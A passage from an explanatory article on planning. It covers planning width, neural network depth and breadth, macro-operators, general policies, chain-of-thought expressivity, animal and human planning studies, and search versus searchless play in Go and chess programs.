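3. Now the hand is full. The robot has to put C down, but not back on A. It puts C on the table.
4. The robot lifts A, and B is clear.

The robot meets the preconditions of each action in a fixed order, which Mao and colleagues call *serialising* them. The order matters because if the robot emptied its hand before clearing A, lifting C would fill it again. The width is the largest number of conditions that the robot must deliberately protect while it works on the next one. Here the width is one, because in step 3 the robot has to keep A clear. It doesn't have to protect A's position on B, since no shortest way of clearing A moves A. The same rule applies at each level of a taller tower,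 so the width is still one for a tower of 300 blocks.

If a problem has width *k* and *N* facts that can be true or false, a backward search can solve it in time that grows at most in proportion to *N*^(*k*+1). This is because every subproblem consists of one fact to achieve and at most *k* facts to protect, which gives about *N* × *N*^*k* combinations. The search can solve each one once and store the answer.

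With *n* blocks, there are *n*(*n* − 1) facts about which block is on which, 3*n* about whether each block is on the table, clear or in the hand, and one about whether the hand is empty, so the total number of facts, *N*, is (*n* + 1)². For the 45 blocks in Chapman's demonstration, *N* is 2,116 and *N*² is about 4.5 million, far less than the 10⁵⁶ configurations he counted.

The bound leaves out polynomial factors for listing the possible actions and orders. It also depends on the strong condition that meeting the preconditions in order doesn't require extra moves, and that every shortest way of achieving the next precondition, while protecting only the chosen facts, leaves the earlier ones intact. The bound applies only to goals that consist of a single fact. Finding the fewest moves to a whole arrangement of blocks remains NP-hard, even though each block on its own is easy.

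Width also has a version for forward search. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) studies an algorithm called IW(*k*), which explores states in order of their distance from the start. It keeps a state only if it makes some combination of up to *k* facts true for the first time, so it expands at most *N*^*k* states. Clearing a block has width 1 in this sense, and putting a particular block on another has width 2. Mao and colleagues proved that a problem of width *k* on their measure has a forward width of at most *k* + 1, though the two measures don't always differ by one.

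Bonet and Geffner also explain why so many standard planning problems have low width. They show that a class of problems has bounded width if some general policy solves every problem in it by a shortest route and an agent can follow that policy by considering only small combinations of facts. The search works without being given the policy. Simple rules and easy search therefore often have the same cause, which is that the task breaks into parts that barely interfere with each other.

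### How large a network must be

Mao and colleagues used width to work out what size of neural network can act as a policy. They studied relational neural networks, which include graph neural networks and transformers. These networks represent objects and the relations between them, and use the same parameters for every object, so they can accept any number of objects. A network's *depth* is its number of layers, and its *breadth* is the largest number of objects it considers together.

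A network can solve a problem of width *k* if its depth grows in proportion to the length of the plan and its breadth is (*k* + 1) times the largest number of objects in a single fact. For clearing a block, the breadth is 4. Each layer applies simple local rules to extend a record of which small combinations of facts the agent could bring about with one more action, so the layers together carry out a search.

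A much smaller network is enough if a simple test on the current state can pick the right action to aim for and the order of its preconditions. The network then tracks only one subgoal at a time and the facts it must keep true. It moves from each subgoal to its first unmet precondition, without comparing alternatives, until it reaches an action the agent can take now. Its depth depends on how deeply the subgoals are nested, not directly on the length of the plan. If every subgoal splits into two more, a plan of a thousand steps needs only about ten levels of nesting.

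Planning problems then fall into three classes, according to how the network has to grow with the number of objects:

| Breadth | Depth | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | Gripper | the robot can move directly between any two rooms, so it needs no route |
| constant | grows | Blocks World, Logistics, Rover, Elevator | few conditions to protect, but chains of subgoals can be long |
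| grows | grows | Sokoban | no simple rule gives the order in which to move the boxes |

These classifications again assume a single-fact goal.

In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. To get a package to an address, an agent loads it into a vehicle, brings the vehicle to the address, and unloads it. Driving doesn't remove the package from the truck, so the agent has no earlier step to protect and the width is zero. The network still needs more depth on larger maps, because it has to find a route for the truck. If there are several packages and the number of trips doesn't matter, the agent can deliver them one after another.

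Sokoban is different because space is scarce and pushes can be irreversible. When several boxes block a corridor, moving one may close off the only place another could go, so the agent can't treat each box as a separate problem and clear them in a fixed order. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning in general. Mao and colleagues conclude that a transformer or similar network of fixed size probably can't solve Sokoban in general, and they expect similar trouble wherever resources such as free space or carrying capacity are limited. A network may still do well on levels of a limited size.

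They tested their predictions about depth by training networks through trial and error on problems with about ten objects, then giving the networks problems with up to 50. The tasks were to select three objects that match one another, to find a route through a Logistics map, and to clear a block. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
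|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching objects, success | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Matching objects, success | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, success | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success | *n*/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clearing a block, moves used | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Clearing a block, moves used | *n*/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The matching task needs two layers because the first choice depends on whether a suitable second object exists, which in turn depends on a third object. Adding one more layer changed the results from failure to perfect. In Logistics, the three-layer network worked on small maps but usually failed on large ones, while a network that repeated its layers more often on larger maps always succeeded.

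Both networks always cleared the block, but the one with three layers used more than four times as many moves with 50 blocks. An agent can eventually clear any block by picking up clear blocks at random and dropping them on the table, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the three-layer network's policy was much cruder.

These experiments were small and used one kind of network. Mao and colleagues chose the formulas for the number of layers by hand, knowing roughly how much depth the tasks required. The results support the predictions about depth but don't test those about breadth, because all the networks had a breadth of 2.

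The number of layers needed also depends on what the network receives as input. If the input states whether one block is anywhere above another, a single rule can find the top of the pile (the block that is above the target and clear), and the number of layers no longer has to grow with the pile. Something outside the network must still work out which blocks are above which.

### Macro-operators

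An agent can sometimes achieve interfering subgoals one at a time by storing sequences of actions. In Rubik's Cube, turning a face to put one piece in place moves others that are already in place. In the 1980s Richard Korf solved the cube with *macro-operators*, fixed sequences of moves that an agent treats as single actions. A macro may temporarily move solved pieces, but it ends with them back in place and one more piece solved. It may rearrange the remaining pieces in any way.

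A table of 238 macros, or stored sequences of moves, can solve a Rubik's Cube from any of its 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Suppose the solver places the 12 edge pieces first and then the 8 corners. The first edge piece can be in 12 places and two orientations, which makes 24 cases. The piece is already correct in one of them, so it needs 23 macros. The second piece has 22 remaining cases and needs 21 macros, and so on until the last edge, which is always correct once the others are placed. The edges need 23 + 21 + … + 3 = 143 macros in total. The corners need 23 + 20 + 17 + 14 + 11 + 8 + 2 = 95, because the way the cube turns rules out some arrangements of the last few.

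The solver has to search for the macros only once. Afterwards it looks up the next piece's position in a table and carries out the macro listed there. It has to remember which macro it is carrying out and how far it has got, because the cube looks disordered again halfway through, and a solver that looked up its next move afresh would probably start a different macro.

Macros can contain other macros, so they can express long plans compactly. With one macro for each height of stack and each ordered pair of pegs, 120 definitions of three items each spell out the whole solution for twenty Hanoi discs. Bäckström and colleagues proved that macros and reactive plans have different strengths, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. Every solvable guest-list problem has a plan short enough to write out in full, but no small and fast reactive plan covers them all. Some of the problems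 that simulate a computer have small and fast reactive plans, but their solutions are too irregular to compress into macros.

### General policies and sketches

Researchers studying *general policies* look for rule sets that solve whole families of problems. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), the problems in such a family share kinds of action but may differ in objects, starting states and goals.

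Bonet and Geffner write such policies as rules about features of the state. To clear a block *x*, for instance, an agent needs only two features, *H* (whether it is holding a block) and *n* (the number of blocks above *x*), and two rules:

- {not *H*, *n* > 0} ↦ {*H*, *n* decreases}: if the hand is empty and there are blocks above *x*, pick one of them up.
- {*H*} ↦ {not *H*}: if the hand is full, put the block down without changing *n*, so anywhere except above *x*.

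The rules specify how the features should change, not which action to take. The agent therefore has to predict the effect of each available action, but only one step ahead.

These rules provably solve the problem for any number of blocks. Some rule applies in every state short of the goal, so the agent never gets stuck. It also can't loop forever, because *n* decreases at every pick-up and never increases. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) shows that the proof depends on the exact wording of the rules. If the second rule allowed *n* to change, the agent could pick up the same block and put it back above *x* forever.

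Four rules are enough for an agent to carry packages across a grid, one at a time, to a target cell. When the agent is holding nothing, it moves closer to the nearest undelivered package and picks it up when it gets there. When it is holding a package, it moves closer to the target and drops the package when it arrives. These rules work for any grid size and any number of packages, so the plan can be arbitrarily long.

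Much of the computation here happens in the features. "Move closer" is a simple rule only if the agent knows the distance, and on a map with obstacles it has to calculate that distance, perhaps as the clerks do. Bonet and Geffner therefore consider how long features take to compute when they derive time bounds, and single out the features that an agent can compute in time proportional to the number of facts. Counting the rules without considering the computation behind the features can make a policy look much simpler than it is.

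*General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) introduced *sketches*, which use the same kind of rule but rely on search to find the actions. Each rule describes a change that the agent should bring about, in any number of actions. For the packages, the single rule "reduce the number of undelivered packages" splits the task into separate deliveries. Delivering one package has width 2, so IW(2) can find the actions for it. A general policy is the special case in which every change takes a single action.

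*On Policy Reuse* (2024) guarantees that combining a sketch with search solves every problem in the family in polynomial time if the sketch can't lead the agent in circles and every subproblem it creates has a width below some fixed limit. Designers can therefore write a detailed set of rules that leaves nothing to search, or a rough set that leaves subproblems that are still easy to solve if their width is small.

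Until recently, people wrote these rules by hand or used programs that learned them from very small examples. The programs had to represent every state of the training problems, which limited them to hundreds of states and features. The method in the 2025 paper by Bonet and Geffner starts from plans that an ordinary planner has found. An algorithm selects features that separate good moves from bad ones and rule out endless loops. If the resulting policy gets stuck or reaches a dead end, the program adjusts its examples and tries again. This method can handle millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features.

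The new method is faster but may miss a policy that the old one would have found. Success on the training problems also doesn't prove that the rules work for the whole family, though people can read the rules and check. Bonet and Geffner contrast these rules with the policies deep neural networks learn, which are opaque and, in their assessment, generally don't carry over to new problems as well. An agent following either kind of policy doesn't need a planner, but in their method a planner had to produce the examples.

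### One pass and many

The results on depth raise the question of what a network with a fixed number of layers can do if it runs more than once. Theorists have worked this out in some detail for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer reads a text and produces one token (a word or part of a word) per pass, and every pass goes through the same number of layers, however long the text is.

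Suppose a text gives a list of instructions for rearranging five cups and asks for their final arrangement. A person would update the arrangement after each instruction. If a standard conjecture is true, a transformer that has to answer in one pass can't find the final arrangement for lists of every length. Its number of layers limits how many updates it can make in sequence, and no known method replaces those updates with a fixed number of parallel steps.

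*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that in a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems using a polynomial number of gates, including gates that test whether a majority of their inputs are on. TC⁰ probably excludes one of the most basic planning problems, which is whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without written steps place them within TC⁰.

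Things change if the transformer can write intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. It reads each token it has written on the next pass, so the text serves as memory. For the cups, it could write down the new arrangement after every instruction. To imitate a general computer, it writes what the computer does at each step, and on later passes reconstructs the contents of the computer's memory from this record. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the number of written steps determines how much the transformer gains:

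| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log *n* | only problems that a computer can solve with working memory of about log *n*, so probably not the one-way streets |
| about *n* | any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cups |
| about *n*² | the one-way streets |
| any polynomial number | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

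The limits assume that the numbers inside the network have only slightly more digits as the text gets longer. The positive results need further idealisations. For example, attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, must average equally over the tokens it selects, and the network must be able to rescale its internal values slightly more flexibly than usual. These results show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a high polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

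An agent that acts in the world gets repeated passes even if it writes nothing, because each action changes the situation and the policy uses the result to choose the next action. After the robot clears a block, the remaining pile shows how much work is left, so the two rules need no other memory. This works as long as the agent can safely act before it has solved the whole problem. The host with the guest list can't, because every decision is final, so he has to try out combinations on paper or in his head first.

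But written steps don't make his problem easy. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, provided its internal representation of each token grows slightly with the length of the text. With polynomially many steps, it can solve the problems that a computer can solve quickly with a short hint for each input length. Jonsson and Backstrom's argument relies on the belief that 3SAT is not one of these problems. If so, no transformer can settle every guest list in a polynomial number of written steps. With unlimited steps, it could try every combination, but 100 guests have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations.

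## Planning behaviour in animals and people

The results on width and depth concern rule sets and networks that someone can write down. Nobody has such a description of a raven or a person, so researchers mostly have to infer from behaviour whether either one plans.

### Saving a tool for later

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether orangutans and bonobos would keep a tool they couldn't use yet. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the procedure. The apes first learned to get a reward by inserting a tube into an apparatus or by reaching a bottle with a hook. The experimenters then blocked access to the reward and offered the useful tool together with three useless objects. After choosing, the ape had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed whatever it had left behind. It could return after an hour, or after 14 hours in one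 experiment, and use the tool if it had taken the useful one. The apes chose the useful tool more often than chance, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that they had planned.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) reported a similar study with five hand-raised ravens, four in each of two conditions. In one, the ravens learned that a certain stone opened a box containing food. In the other, they had 35 training trials exchanging a token with a human for food. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so a specialised instinct is unlikely to explain success.

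In the test, the bird chose from a tray that held the stone or token and three useless objects. The box or the human appeared later, in a different place. In two of the experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food, which the bird could eat at once instead. The table shows the experiments in the order the ravens did them, with totals for all birds.

| Delay | Small food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
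|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 (89%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 (74%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 (94%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| almost none | yes | 42 of 42 (100%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |

A bird choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time, or 20% when the food was on the tray. The ravens also usually used what they had chosen. After the 17-hour delay, for example, they used 16 of the 17 stones and 23 of the 24 tokens.

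Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons for thinking that the ravens planned. All the birds chose correctly on their first test, before they could have formed a habit of saving things. They also chose the stone or token more often when the wait for the better food was shorter. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay should have made no difference if the birds had simply come to like these objects.

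But the plan has only two dependent steps, taking the object from the tray and using it to get the food. Its horizon is therefore very short in steps, and the long delay between them doesn't make it hard.

### How value passes back

Lind simulated both studies with an animal that learns by association and never imagines the future. It stores two kinds of number. The first, v(S→B), is the learned value of responding to a stimulus S with a behaviour B, such as taking a token. The second, w(S), is the learned value of the stimulus itself. When the animal responds to S with B and then meets a new stimulus S′, it updates both numbers:

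Δv(S→B) = α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B))

Δw(S) = α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S))

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of S′, which Lind set to 6 for the better food. The learning rate α is 0.2, so each number moves a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever came next.

Suppose a raven takes a token, meets a human, hands the token over and gets the food. Meeting the human now has a value of 1.2, a fifth of 6. The token still has none, because the human was worth nothing when the raven took it. On the second trial, the token leads to a human worth 1.2, so its own value rises to 0.24. If both values start at zero and we ignore the small cost that Lind attached to each action, they grow like this:

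| Rewarded trials | Value of the human | Value of the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 2.98 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

After the 35 training trials of the bartering condition, the token is worth almost as much as the food. Psychologists call such a stimulus a conditioned reinforcer. It can give value to whatever comes before it, so the animal can learn a chain of responses backwards from the reward. The clerks with their boards also passed numbers back from the goal, but the raven updates only the value of the stimulus it has just encountered.

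The simulated animal picks each behaviour with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the behaviour's learned value and β controls how closely the animal follows these values. Lind set β to 1 and gave the small food a value of 2. Once the animal has learned the values, it takes an object worth 6 about 55 times (e⁴) as often as the small food. It appears to resist temptation for the sake of a later reward, although it only compares two stored numbers. The delay hardly matters, because the values stay in long-term memory.

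A simpler version of the model, without w, fails. Food never directly follows taking the token, so that response gains no value and the simulated ravens increasingly choose the small food. An experimenter who considered only this simple kind of learning would wrongly rule out association altogether.

### How well the simulation fits

The full model reproduces the main patterns in both studies with the same settings throughout. The simulated animals prefer the useful objects from the start, because training has already given these objects value. As in the studies, the simulated ravens do better than the simulated apes, because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless.

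Lind also answers the argument from delay, suggesting that the ravens' perfect score in the last experiment could come from learning during the study. They had collected many more rewards by then, and food immediately followed every correct choice, whereas in the earlier experiments it followed only every second time a bird picked up the right object. Kabadayi and Osvath could have ruled out learning as the explanation by giving half the birds the short delay first.

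The simulation matches the ravens' behaviour only approximately. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did. Lind suggests this may be because the real birds had long experience with people and objects. In the bartering condition, the simulated birds almost never chose the small food over the token, but the real ones did in 15 of 56 trials when they had to wait. Nobody had measured how much the ravens preferred the better food, so the values of 6 and 2 are guesses. A smaller gap between them would make the simulated birds choose the small food more often, but would also make the perfect score in the last experiment harder to reproduce.

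The simulation matches the apes' behaviour least well in Mulcahy and Call's control experiment, where an ape got the reward for coming back with the right tool and didn't have to use it. The apes brought the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Mulcahy and Call had reasoned that if conditioning explained the other results, the apes should do equally well here. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in this experiment, and that it is hard to know what to expect from the apes.

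### The case for planning

In a 2018 reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind accepts that the ravens' behaviour meets this definition, but his simulated animals meet it too, and he adds that these simulated animals can't simulate outcomes or reorganise information internally. So the two sides could agree that ravens plan in this sense and still disagree about whether ravens search.

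Osvath argued in a statement from Lund University that such tasks require several abilities working together, including inhibition and different forms of memory. In the simulation, self-control emerges from the learned values, which is evidence against inhibition as a separate requirement. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can also save tokens for a later exchange, but its interpretation is more cautious. It says the apes might have picked the token because of its history of rewards, and handed it over later because they had also learned to do that.

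Lind's model can't yet account for some evidence from birds that store food. Kabadayi and Osvath cite experiments in which scrub jays stored the kind of food that would be missing at a particular place the next morning, and others in which jays prepared for a future hunger that differed from their present one. The model doesn't include hunger or any other changing motivation. Lind thinks such states could be added, and suspects that these birds rely on inborn specialisations.

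*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) treats raven planning as an open question, but argues that birds have abilities besides association. For instance, chicks without any relevant experience can get round a barrier by first moving away from what they want. This makes a purely associative account of birds less plausible in general, but doesn't show that the ravens compared possible futures.

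A better test might be to change the value of the reward after training, then let the animal choose without giving it further rewards to learn from. An animal that predicts the outcome should adjust immediately, while one that relies on stored values should carry on as before. But in some cases an animal could also pass this test by using the successor representation, which stores how often each situation tends to follow from the present one, separately from what those situations are worth. If the reward loses its value, the animal can recalculate its choice without simulating the steps in between.

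### People and the two-step task

Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the most influential experiment, the two-step task. Suppose that door A usually leads to a red room and door B to a blue one, but each occasionally leads to the other room. A player opens door A, ends up in the blue room and wins money there. A player who only repeats choices that won money will choose A again, while one who uses a model of where the doors lead will choose B, since it leads to the blue room more often.

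The original study found a mixture of choices that looked like planning and choices that looked like habit. Some later researchers showed that more sophisticated learning from past rewards could produce the apparent planning, while others argued that the apparent habit could come from planning with a mistaken model of the task.

### Searching in four-in-a-row

Two steps are also too few to show how far ahead someone can look. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

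One model of a human player combines simple rules with search. It estimates the value of a position by adding up weighted features, such as pieces near the centre and two or three pieces in a potential row, and subtracting the same sum for the opponent. It explores the most promising line of play first. Suppose Black's two best moves seem to be worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first and finds a reply for White that reduces its value to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the model explores it next. The model drops moves that look much worse than the best one, and it sometimes overlooks features, as an inattentive player would.

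Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each of 40 players, and it correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting. Its predictions also correlated with how long people thought and where they looked. Versions without search predicted people's choices less well. In one position, for instance, the version without search rated a losing move above one that led to a draw, and a player had to look ten moves ahead to see why the other move drew.

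The fitted search depth was usually between four and six moves. It rose by about a quarter of a move per session as 30 people practised over five sessions. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of about 63%. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper search and 46 to fewer oversights. The feature weights didn't improve in this group. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, who started with worse weights, both the weights and search depth improved.

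These depths are inferred from a model and depend mainly on the parameter that determines when it stops searching. They are higher than people's own reports suggest. The model often continues searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower depths. The increase in depth with practice is more secure, because it appeared across a range of stopping thresholds.

When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, their fitted search depth increased but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper. The additional search would not have been detectable from their results alone.

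The study also leaves a role for pattern recognition. In a memory test, 84% of experienced players correctly reconstructed three pieces in a row on one board, compared with 42% of beginners. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who recognise such features more easily can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper. If they are right, better rules are one reason for the deeper search. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

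### A network that predicts people better

The version without search failed, but it used only a handful of features, so a much richer set of rules might still succeed. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained networks to predict human moves from 10.9 million games on the mobile app. Each network took a position and calculated the probability of every move in a single pass, without explicitly searching future positions.

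The largest network predicted 41.7% of moves in games it wasn't trained on, compared with 34.9% for the search model. Both used one set of parameters for all players, so the search model scored lower than it did when van Opheusden and colleagues fitted it to individual players.

People may still search when they play, even though the network predicts their moves better than the search model does. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma used the network to estimate how predictable people are, then examined positions where it disagreed with the search model. They found that people like to open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason, and that the search model sometimes failed to block an immediate threat because it had discarded the defensive move too early. Adding the corner preference to the search model and giving such threats more weight closed about a tenth of the gap between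 it and the network.

The network has no explicit search, yet it matched human choices more closely than a system that does. Its many layers might still carry out something like a search, but finding out would require examining how the network works internally.

### Inferring a plan from a fitted model

The 2026 review by Kuperwajs and colleagues explains that planning is an internal process nobody can observe directly, so researchers mainly fit a model to people's choices and check how well it predicts them. Psychologists have studied chess since the 1940s but still have no model that describes step by step how people plan in the game.

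A model that fits behaviour well shows that its mechanism is enough to produce that behaviour. Lind's simulation therefore weakens the claim that saving a tool requires imagining the future, but it can't show that ravens don't imagine it. He concludes that nobody can rule out association as a complete explanation. In the four-in-a-row model, simple features and a fairly shallow search account for much of how people play, but other mechanisms might account for it equally well.

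Harder tasks can rule out some simple accounts of planning. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) tested people on problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. For each group of problems, the model that best matched people's initial plans had exactly the planning depth the problems required. Someone who seems to look only one step ahead on an easy problem may therefore be able to plan much further ahead on a harder one.

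Researchers can also observe part of people's search by letting them try out moves on a practice board before committing to one, as in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* (2022). Participants explored only a limited number of moves and concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had made possible, which led them to overlook their opponent's winning moves. This is more direct evidence that people generate alternatives before choosing. But the practice board meant that participants didn't have to imagine the positions, so people may search differently without one.

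## Trained networks that play with and without search

In many game-playing programs, the network that suggests moves and the search that examines them are separate components, so researchers can switch off the search and measure how much worse the program plays. Nobody can do the same with a person's ability to look ahead.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind (2017), Google's AI laboratory, describes AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go, as its own teacher. The program started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how its two components work together. A neural network takes a position and, in one pass, produces a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these numbers to explore continuations:

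1. From the current position, the search follows a line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
2. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions it has reached through that move so far. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
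3. The network evaluates the new position, and the search updates Q and N for every move on the line.
4. After 1,600 of these runs, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.4. Evaluations run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, untried moves have a Q of 0, and for simplicity U is P/(1 + N). The search tries A first, and the network rates the resulting position at 0.2. A's score is now 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is higher than B's 0.4, so the search tries A again. This time it finds a strong reply for the opponent, and the network rates the resulting position at −0.2. A's average evaluation falls to 0 and its score falls to 0.2, below B's 0.4, so the search tries B next.

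By the end, the search may have tried A 400 times and B 1,200 times. Training then shifts the network's probabilities for this position from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.25 and 0.75, and its evaluation towards the actual result of the game. In later games the search starts from better suggestions and finds better moves, which the network then learns.

To measure what search contributes during play, Silver and colleagues let the fully trained network play without it, always choosing the move with the highest probability. The programs with search had five seconds per move.

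| Program | Search in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | no | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as a searching program that had beaten a professional Go player two years earlier. But its rating was 2,130 Elo points below that of the full system. Taken literally, these ratings mean that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

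Of the four tests for telling rules from search, the network without search passes only the one on unseen configurations, since Go games soon reach new positions. It fails the test on using extra thinking time because it always makes a single pass. The full system clearly passes that test, since the 2,130-point rating gain comes from extra computation with the same parameters. It also passes the test on comparing candidate plans, because the search tree shows the candidates and their values. The ratings come from a single board size, so they don't test how the number of rules grows.

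### Chess in one step

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build a strong chess player that never searches during play. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves, which would have taken about 24 years to label one at a time.

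The largest network in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It receives a position and one legal move, and predicts which of 128 intervals contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. To play, the program repeats this for every legal move, usually about 30, and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never generates the opponent's reply or any later position.

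Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that also included AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. They entered each program in three versions, one with its usual search and two without search. One of the searchless versions plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability. The other evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best position.

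| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, evaluations only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, evaluations only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2711 | 99.8% |

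Search adds 478 rating points to AlphaZero's better searchless version and 440 to Leela's. The transformer finished 412 points below Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate. Memorization can't explain its puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data.

In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost games that programs would play on, that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the ratings come from fast online games and nobody has tested the networks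 at classical time controls.

In chess, a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the transformer receives only the current position, so it can't detect that a repetition is coming. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that treats a move as a draw if it would complete the third repetition. The program still can't look ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

The network also sometimes fails to finish games it has practically won. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues labelled the move with a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate took three moves or thirty. Unlike the rules for clearing a block, these labels contain no measure of progress once the win is certain, so the network may start on one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of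 them look winning, which means the player had some help from search.

Both problems come from missing information and could be solved without search. A network with access to the game's history could detect repetitions, and labels that distinguished short mates from long ones would favor moves that make progress toward mate.

### Stronger networks and longer combinations

The strongest searchless player so far comes from Leela's developers and their collaborators. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 191 million parameters that treats each square as a separate input and adapts its attention to the way pieces move. It reached a rating of 2374 with a single pass per move, and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues has a rating of 2299 on the same scale, and the single-pass version of the new model needs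 less than a fiftieth of its computation per move.

Ruoss and colleagues also sorted their puzzles by difficulty. Stockfish did best at every level, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and then the transformer, which came close to AlphaZero. Miłosz and colleagues report that the single-pass Chessformer network solved 93.9% of a random sample of 100,000 Lichess puzzles, but only 60.0% of those rated 2400 or higher. A puzzle's rating reflects how often people solve it.

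The network was also tested on positions with a forced checkmate in one to five moves, where it had to play every move correctly. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the remaining mate is as hard as an average mate in four, dividing the success rate for mates in five by the rate for mates in four gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move. The estimate is 58.0/77.2, or about 75%.

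| Moves to checkmate | Solved completely | Estimated success on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

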